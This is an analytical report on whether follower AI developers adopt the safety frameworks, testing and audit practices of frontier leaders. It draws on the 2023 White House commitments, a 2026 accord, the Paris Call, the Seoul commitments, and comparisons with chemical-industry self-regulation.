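# What makes fast-following AI developers adopt safety practices set by leaders

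## Leaders, followers and how the spread of a safety practice can be measured

Developers of general-purpose AI models differ widely in how they handle severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Since September 2023 a few companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies on these risks, tested their models for dangerous abilities before release and reported the results. They count as leaders because their models define the current frontier and because other companies copy their safety practices or are urged to. Fast followers are companies that reach similar capabilities some months later, or that build products on the leaders' models. Whether they adopt the same practices depends on some mix of law, commercial pressure, imitation and professional opinion.

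A leader's precautions cover only its own models, and other developers' models soon gain the abilities that prompted them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which tracks models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lists an October 2026 report on one such model, GLM 5.3. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases.

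### Kinds of follower

A second-tier model developer trains its own models and competes directly with the leaders. One example is Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, unsettled American rivals in July 2026. Moonshot began selling its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, put the price at half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the only model then ahead of it on one widely used index.

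A cloud-dependent startup rents computing power or its underlying model from a larger firm, which could in principle attach safety conditions to the contract. Magic, an American startup that builds coding models, announced in 2024 that it would train them on supercomputers built with Google Cloud. An agent company sells software that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, usually using another firm's model. One example is Cognition, which launched the coding agent Devin in 2024. The categories overlap, since a firm may train one model, rent another and sell an agent that uses both.

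Good measurements exist of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score on a composite index of benchmarks to when the weights of an open model with that score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. The gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026 because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

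These figures may make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, written after the release of DeepSeek-R1, analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. One plausible reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the tests they can see. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

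Even so, a lead of a few months affects the incentives of both leaders and followers. A leader that held a model back for four extra weeks of testing would lose nearly half of a 64-day lead. A follower that did the same would go from 64 to 92 days behind, but it could read the leader's published test results before finishing its own model and know roughly which dangers to look for.

### The practices and what they demand

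A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the actions it then takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, and described the usual contents as model evaluations, capability thresholds and security measures. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by the model. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and it then needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A few people can write a framework in some weeks or months without delaying any other work, and the expense begins when a model reaches a threshold and the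 company does what it committed to do.

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires specialists whom a small company rarely employs. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Evaluators also have to draw out everything the model can do, using good prompts, suitable tools and versions that do not refuse, because a superficial test produces a reassuring result whatever the model is capable of. Thorough testing takes computing time as well as money for salaries. If the tests come before release, as most frameworks intend, they also delay it by days or weeks.

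A system card is a report published with a model or product that describes its test results, limits and safeguards. Writing one takes little extra work if the developer has already run the tests, but without them there is little to report. Outside testing means giving an independent evaluator access, ideally before release and with enough time to find problems. This may cost little, but the developer gives up some control over its schedule and over what the public learns.

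Protecting model weights takes ongoing work. Frameworks describe security measures that become stricter as models become more dangerous, up to defences against highly capable attackers, and these measures affect hiring, hardware and researchers' daily habits. Open-weight developers have no reason to protect a model's weights after releasing them, since anyone can then copy them. A company that builds agents on a rented model has no weights to guard, and its supplier has usually done the capability tests. It still has to test the finished product, with whatever permissions to browse, buy or delete it has given the software, and report the results.

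Developers seldom publish what any of this costs them, so there are no good figures to set beside these descriptions.

### Four levels of adoption

Some statistics count a company as having adopted a safety practice when it signs a pledge, and others when it publishes a document, carries out the practice, or has an outsider verify that it did. These measures produce very different totals.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, making twenty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compared the resulting policies and found twelve. All twelve included commitments to deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven included commitments to secure model weights. Nine defined capability thresholds, and eight set out conditions under which the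 company would halt development. Only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it. The number of companies that had adopted serious pre-release testing could therefore be given as twenty, twelve or seven, and even those seven had only promised to do it.

The wording of the documents also matters, because Magic, xAI and Cohere have all published frameworks, but these differ in what they commit to and which harms they cover. Magic's policy lists four threats and commits the company to developing detailed evaluations for them later, before it deploys frontier coding models. xAI's framework sets out procedures that the company "may utilize". Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR does not list biological weapons among the threats it covers.

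Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy and resources, then separate those structures from their everyday work, which sociologists call decoupling. The idea fits safety frameworks uncomfortably well, but a lack of published evidence doesn't always indicate decoupling. A company may run tests and publish nothing, out of commercial caution or because it lacks the staff to write them up. In such cases, published material sets a lower limit on what the company does. Only outside verification, by someone with sufficient access and the freedom to report, can settle whether a company's practice matches its framework.

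### Routes by which a practice spreads

Companies in the same field tend to become alike even when nobody has shown that their shared practices are better. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell gave the standard account in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, a reprint of their 1983 article). They argued that the pressure to become alike had come to stem less from market competition and more from the state and the professions, and they described three processes that produce it.

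- **Coercion.** An organisation conforms because a government, or another body on which it depends, requires it to. A law that obliges large developers to publish a framework is the plain case.
- **Imitation.** Under uncertainty, organisations copy a model that looks successful. A young company with no idea what a safety framework should contain can take a leader's and change the details.
- **Professional norms.** People who share training, employers and meetings come to share a view of what competent work looks like. Safety researchers who move between laboratories carry such views with them, and so does guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers.

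For the AI industry, a fourth route, the market, should be added. Here a buyer, insurer or supplier makes the practice a condition of doing business. DiMaggio and Powell's coercion partly covers this, since it includes pressure from any organisation that another depends on. Market pressure should still be treated separately from legislation, because a company can change customers or cloud providers more easily than it can escape a legislature's authority. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to obtain certification under the environmental standard ISO 14001 (Potoski and Prakash, 2005, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*), which gave suppliers that wanted its orders a reason to certify whatever they thought of the standard.

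The routes leave different traces. Legal coercion should produce adoption around the date a law takes effect, and little adoption among firms below the law's threshold. A market condition should appear in a contract, and adoption should follow the sale. Imitation and professional norms are harder to identify. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review by Eva Boxenbaum and Stefan Jonsson, warns that many researchers got the causal order backwards by using similarity to explain why a practice spread, when similarity is a possible result of the spread. If two companies' frameworks have the same headings, one company may have copied the other, or both may equally have been responding to the same law.

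### Responsible Care: a pledge without sanctions

Environmental policy researchers have long studied whether voluntary codes change what companies do, and they have had far better data than anyone has on AI. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association launched in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was poor. Thousands of people had died after the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

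Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Firms had to have a process for reducing pollution but could decide how much to reduce it. They assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

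King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American law requires of manufacturing plants. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each line of business and each year they then estimated the emissions to be expected from a plant of a given size. A plant's score was the difference between actual and expected emissions:

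relative emissions = E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

where E is the plant's weighted emissions, s is its size, and the other terms are estimates for its sector in that year. A positive score means a plant dirtier than its peers.

Firms were more likely to be members if they had higher scores, were in dirtier sectors or had well-known names. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on the relative-emissions scale. This difference was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. In a second model, which compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That estimate depended entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that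 it made members improve faster.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the speed-up after 1990 came from firms outside Responsible Care, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. From the industry totals alone, the programme would have seemed to speed up its members' progress. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn attention to the firms that had not joined. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier at the start than they were.

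### ISO 14001: a standard with audits

ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996, has formal requirements similar to those of Responsible Care. A facility must review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and set up a system for finding and correcting problems, but it does not have to show that pollution has fallen. The standard differs from Responsible Care mainly in its use of outside auditors. A facility may declare its own compliance, but the organisation strongly encourages third-party certification, and certified facilities are audited every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

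Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had certification by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent out of compliance with air-pollution rules. The raw figure was 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest, a difference of about four days a year. Because facilities chose whether to certify, this gap reflects both the effect of the standard and other differences between those that joined and those that did not. Potoski and Prakash therefore modelled the decision to join, using inspections, size, past compliance, neighbourhood and other factors, and then estimated compliance with a correction for that decision. They estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by more than seven percentage points, which they give as about 25 days a year.

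The corrected figure is so much larger because the facilities that joined were not already the most compliant. Facilities with a perfect record and facilities that were never in compliance were the least likely to certify, and those in the middle were the most likely. The correction implies that, if they had not joined, the joiners would have broken the rules more often than the other facilities.

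The result depends heavily on the model, which assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. That assumption is questionable, since a plant with more to emit has more opportunities to break the rules. Potoski and Prakash report that the finding holds without this assumption, but the correction then depends only on the model's statistical form. Some facilities may also have certified partway through the two years in question. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) also found that ISO 14001 members comply better on average, and that they pollute less.

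The two studies cannot establish that audits made the difference between the programmes, because one measured emissions and the other legal compliance, and the programmes also differed in who sponsored them and what membership was worth. However, managers and regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed said that the outside audit guarded against shirking. The American nuclear industry provides some further support. King and Lenox report that its safety association twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones rely on pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of government regulation.

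### Selection effects and free riding

Both studies had to deal with a selection effect, because companies that sign differ from those that do not. In discussions of AI pledges, the usual worry is that careful companies sign and receive credit for care they were already taking. A simple comparison of signers with non-signers would then overstate what the pledge achieved. In the chemical industry the bias could run the other way, because dirtier firms had more reason to want a respectable label to protect them. An AI developer with a poor reputation for safety might sign for the same reason, so researchers have to establish the direction of the bias case by case.

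Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, names adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the main challenges to such schemes. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join to shield themselves from criticism. Moral hazard occurs when members find, after signing, that nobody is checking and do less than they promised. Free riding is the wider problem of companies benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. A company can do this without joining because, as Jennifer Nash points out, many of a trade association's collective benefits also reach non-members. If the leaders' testing persuades the public and legislators that AI companies are responsible, a follower that tests nothing shares in the goodwill and saves the expense. A follower can also free ride by signing and then not doing the work.

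King and Lenox could separate these possibilities because the law had forced thousands of plants to report the same figures for ten years. They remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of these, because it has only a few dozen relevant companies, no common measure of harm and a short history. The available evidence is cruder: what a company did before it signed a commitment, whether it changed its practices when a law or contract took effect, and whether a similar company under no such pressure did the same. Dates are also hard to interpret, because more than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, when the Seoul signers' deadline fell, the European Union issued its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California passed Senate Bill 53. A framework published that year could be a response to any of these, or the company might have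 written it anyway.

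## Pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026: early signers, late signers and firms left out

The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration negotiated with AI companies in 2023 avoid part of this difficulty, because sixteen companies signed nearly the same text on three known dates. Researchers later scored all sixteen against it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. In September 2026 the Trump administration obtained a different, shorter pledge from six companies, and most of the industry did not take part.

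### The eight commitments of 2023

Two of the commitments dealt with product safety. Signers promised to have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, self-replication and social harms such as bias. Signers also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to set up or join a forum for common standards.

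Two more commitments, on security, were to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The last four, listed under public trust, were to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what the companies' models could and could not do, study social risks, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The pledge carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking that companies kept it.

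The scope of the commitments changed between the first two waves. In July they applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September they applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Both versions exempted every model already on the market, but the September version covered more of the future models of a company well behind the frontier. Its next flagship model would fall within the pledge, whereas under the July wording it could have released models for years without any of them qualifying.

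### What the signers could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had done what the passage described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole group settled disagreements.

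The two scorers agreed in 363 cases, or 75.6%. That is modest for yes-or-no questions, since two people awarding points at random in the same proportions would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. One indicator is whether a company takes steps to "protect children", which could mean blocking abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots.

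The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). IBM was next at 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and they averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten.

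The table shows the results for each commitment. The figures for members and non-members come from adding up the point-by-point scores that Wang and colleagues published.

| Commitment | Indicators | Six Forum members | Ten other signers | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 67% | 17% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 83% | 35% | 53% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 44% | 10% | 23% |
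| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 2 | 75% | 10% | 34% |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 4 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 81% | 54% | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 75% | 43% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% | 35% |

The total scores overstate the followers' performance. Half of the sixteen companies made no audio or image models, but the scorers still gave them the points for marking AI-generated audio and images. Without that commitment, the average falls to 70.5% for Forum members and 33.5% for the other companies.

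The gap between Forum members and other signers is widest on the practices that matter most for severe risks. All six Forum members had public evidence of internal red-teaming, but only Nvidia did among the ten other signers. Outside red-teaming was more common than internal red-teaming in that group, with evidence from Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the pledge. Five of the six Forum members had published safety evaluations, and none of the other signers had.

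Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a low score does not usually prove that a company did nothing. The sixth commitment did require public reports, and says they should include the safety evaluations a company has carried out. Followers that ran such evaluations on a model within the pledge's scope but did not publish the results were therefore breaking that commitment, while those that ran none had nothing to report. Either way, more than fifteen months after the September signing, the pledge had not led any of those eight companies to publish safety evaluations that the scorers could credit.

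The paper reports the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the whole difference comes from Palantir. The detailed score table gives Palantir all three points, for a total of 11 out of 48 across all companies, while the text lists it among the companies with none, for a total of 8. The text also puts the overall scores of Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% each, but the table has 46.7% and 40%. The table's scores match the published average of 44.6% for the September signers and Adobe's score of 36.7%, or 11 points out of 30. If Palantir deserved no points for weight security, the September average would drop only to 43.3%.

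### Early signing and membership of the Forum

Early signers and Forum members both scored higher on average, but the two groups are almost identical. The July 2023 signers were the six companies that were in the Forum by the end of 2024, plus Inflection, the start-up that built the chatbot Pi. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. Without it, the July average rises from 69.0% to 74.4%, the same as the Forum's. The scores therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum.

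Inflection signed early, never joined and scored like a latecomer, but it is a poor test case because Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the scoring period ended. A year after the first seven companies signed, *MIT Technology Review* asked them how they had kept their promises, and only Inflection did not reply.

The Forum may have helped its members, since it publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies carry out voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month they promised the White House that they would establish or join such a forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members also earned a point almost automatically, because companies got credit on one indicator for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without that indicator, members still average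 73.6% and the others 41.7%, so it explains very little of the gap.

The Forum's four founders all scored higher than the two companies that joined later. Longer membership may have improved the founders' practices, or the companies most concerned about safety may have founded the Forum. Nobody has published scores from before July 2023 that would help decide between these explanations.

Company size explains less than one might expect. Of the ten signers outside the Forum, the six listed companies (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce) averaged 41.7%, and the four start-ups (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) averaged 39.2%. Even without Apple, the listed companies averaged only 47.3%, far below Anthropic and OpenAI, which were young companies themselves. The six Forum members were all building general-purpose models at or near the frontier, so they had more reason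 than a software company such as Adobe to employ people who test for biological or cyber risks.

A selection effect probably explains much of the rest. The administration began with the most prominent developers and asked for practices that some of them already had. OpenAI, for example, published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before signing, that described how outside experts had probed the model. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence from the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for work done before the pledge existed. Because both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, they hypothesize that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They did not score any company that had stayed out, so the study compares signers only with each other and cannot show whether signing changed any of them.

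The pledge sometimes suited followers poorly. Strict protection of model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other firms' models. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for a particular role in the supply chain, with precise goals and regular public progress reports. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, told Axios (2023) days after signing that he welcomed early government attention but thought companies serving businesses needed different rules from those serving consumers.

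### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls what appears to be the same document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks other questions remain open.

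Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
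3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Its text says that codifying the steps might make sense in time.

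The external audit is the main advance on 2023, when the White House arranged no checking. However, the auditor assesses whether a company's own controls work, so a company with undemanding controls could pass. ISO 14001 audits have the same limitation. The audit reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers involves publishing them, so a follower that wanted to copy the leaders' controls would learn little from the process.

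The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published one after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The timetable sets no date by which auditors must finish any work, so a company can meet every deadline without having been audited.

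Even if all six meet the deadlines, the accord may deserve little of the credit. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

Meta would be a more informative case. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers and found that Meta's rejects review before release and does not mention external audits. If Meta now hires an auditor without being legally required to, it would be reasonable to credit the accord. That conclusion would still be tentative, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord himself.

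Zuckerberg first discussed the idea for the accord with House Speaker Mike Johnson when they sat together at a state dinner, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. He then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent out a draft before a White House lunch, where Huang helped persuade other guests. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but neither company signed.

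Their reasons are unclear, but a lack of suitable practices is probably not among them, since both signed in July 2023 and scored well above average. Microsoft also doesn't seem to object to outside scrutiny. In 2023 it proposed that a new regulator license powerful models, which goes much further than the accord, and it signed another declaration on AI safety six weeks after the lunch.

### Smaller developers and the writing of the rules

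Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was one "that the whole industry could come to". No small developer signed it, and it is not known whether any were invited. A few executives of very large companies reportedly drafted it with help from administration officials. Of the six signers, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Nvidia was the only one that had signed with the September 2023 group, and it is included as much for being the dominant maker of AI chips as for developing models.

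Cohere criticized this way of making rules sixteen days before the accord, in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (13 September 2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a handful of dominant companies writing them for everyone while also influencing how fast the technology develops and asking for exemptions from competition law. He called this a cartel. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported the same complaint about a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley".

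Gomez supported his case with the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the American securities regulator designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for adding others. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The firms charged the companies whose securities they rated, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits the accord's third layer quite well, since each AI company will hire its own auditor.

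Cohere has an obvious interest here, because it competes with the companies it criticises and standards designed around their budgets would cost it proportionately more. It also scored only 43.3% on the 2023 commitments, with no published safety evaluations and no public evidence that it secures its model weights. But its argument about who writes the rules does not depend on its own record. The accord's signers have agreed to develop standards together and have accepted that governments may later turn the accord's steps into law. Followers could then be bound by requirements that six larger companies wrote without them.

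The federal government's rules for reviewing models give the complaint more support. After an executive order in June 2026, the administration wrote a voluntary framework for examining certain powerful models before release. It finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, relays a Semafor report that officials previewed it that month to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules.

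This secrecy blocks imitation, because a start-up that wants to take part cannot prepare a model for a government review whose criteria it has never seen. Security concerns may justify withholding some of the tests, but they would hardly justify keeping the whole procedure secret.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a declaration with a very different set of signers. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), published the next day, listed six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both list Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc also lists the Japanese developer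 Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Most of the other Paris signers are followers. Cohere also signed in Paris, which suggests that it objected more to who wrote the rules, as Gomez had said, than to pledges themselves.

On paper, the Paris Call does more for followers than the accord. Its signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and tools. If that happens, a small developer could use methods it could not afford to invent. Developers also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having a means of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The limit to models within their control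 matters for companies such as Mistral that release open-weight models, because no developer can shut down a copy that someone else is running. On open-weight models, the signers only acknowledge that people stripping out safeguards is a danger and that it is important to deal with it.

The wording on outside testing is much weaker than the accord's. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that has never let an outsider test its models could sign without changing anything. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. It also repeats a fault of the 2023 commitments by addressing "developers of frontier models", although its signers include Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters,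 and Hugging Face, best known for hosting other people's models.

Only two of the eight followers that signed in September 2023 signed either of the 2026 pledges. Nvidia signed the accord and Cohere signed the Paris Call. Adobe, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed neither.

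## The Seoul commitments: which of twenty signers published a safety framework

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are easier to check than either pledge to the White House, because each signer had to publish a specific kind of document by a set date. They also had a wider international reach, as seven of the sixteen companies that signed at the Seoul summit were based in Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

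### What the signers promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered promises. Signers agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also agreed to set out in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. Each company had to show how it had done this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The signers also reaffirmed a list of existing practices that follows the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item.

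The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody was assigned to check compliance. A company could change its approach if it explained the change publicly. The text contained no exception for what competitors might do.

The Seoul definition of frontier AI covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer that always stays two months behind the leaders might never have a model the promises cover. The White House wording of September 2023 avoided this gap by referring to each company's own best model. A follower that signed in Seoul still had to publish a framework, but it could write one about models it did not yet have.

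### Twelve frameworks from twenty signers

Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined the original sixteen signers. The UK Government recorded additional signers on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signers. Six others had published nothing. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

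| Signer | First framework | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.0 in February 2026, version 3.4 by November 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2 in April 2025, separate document on legal duties in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit | Version 3.0 in September 2025 |
| Magic, Naver | Mid-2024 | No revision on METR's December 2025 list |
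| Meta | February 2025 | New version in April 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft | February 2025 | No revision on METR's December 2025 list |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Full version in August 2025 |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | No revision on METR's December 2025 list |
| IBM, Samsung | None on severe risks | Other documents, as described above |
| Mistral | None by December 2025 | Signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 |
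| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Disputed | See below |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | No later publication known |

The total did not change over the following winter. Williams and Freund still counted Anthropic and eleven others in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), their analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

It is unclear whether Zhipu has published a framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded its framework as published and partly implemented. A month later METR listed Zhipu among the companies that had not published one. The institute relied partly on companies' answers to a survey, which may explain the difference. Because the signers pledged to publish a framework, METR's test of whether they had done so is more relevant.

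The Seoul pledge cannot have caused the three leaders' frameworks, because all three existed before the companies signed. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. OpenAI's came three months after Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's eight months after, so imitation is plausible. But the British government was also pressing developers for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, ahead of its summit, and might have obtained the same documents without Anthropic's example.

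The evidence is better for followers. Seven of the nine that published did so around the Paris deadline. The EU finished its Code of Practice in July 2025 and California passed Senate Bill 53 that September, both too late to explain a cluster in February. Meta states at the beginning of its first framework that the framework is in line with the Seoul commitments. METR also knew of no framework from a company that had not signed the pledge. The deadline therefore probably determined when most of these companies published, and whether some of them published at all.

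The effect did not last in the same way, as xAI is the only follower with a revised framework on METR's December 2025 list. The evidence that followers implemented their frameworks is even weaker. The Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answer, and could not tell how far Meta had implemented its framework.

### Followers' frameworks beside a leader's

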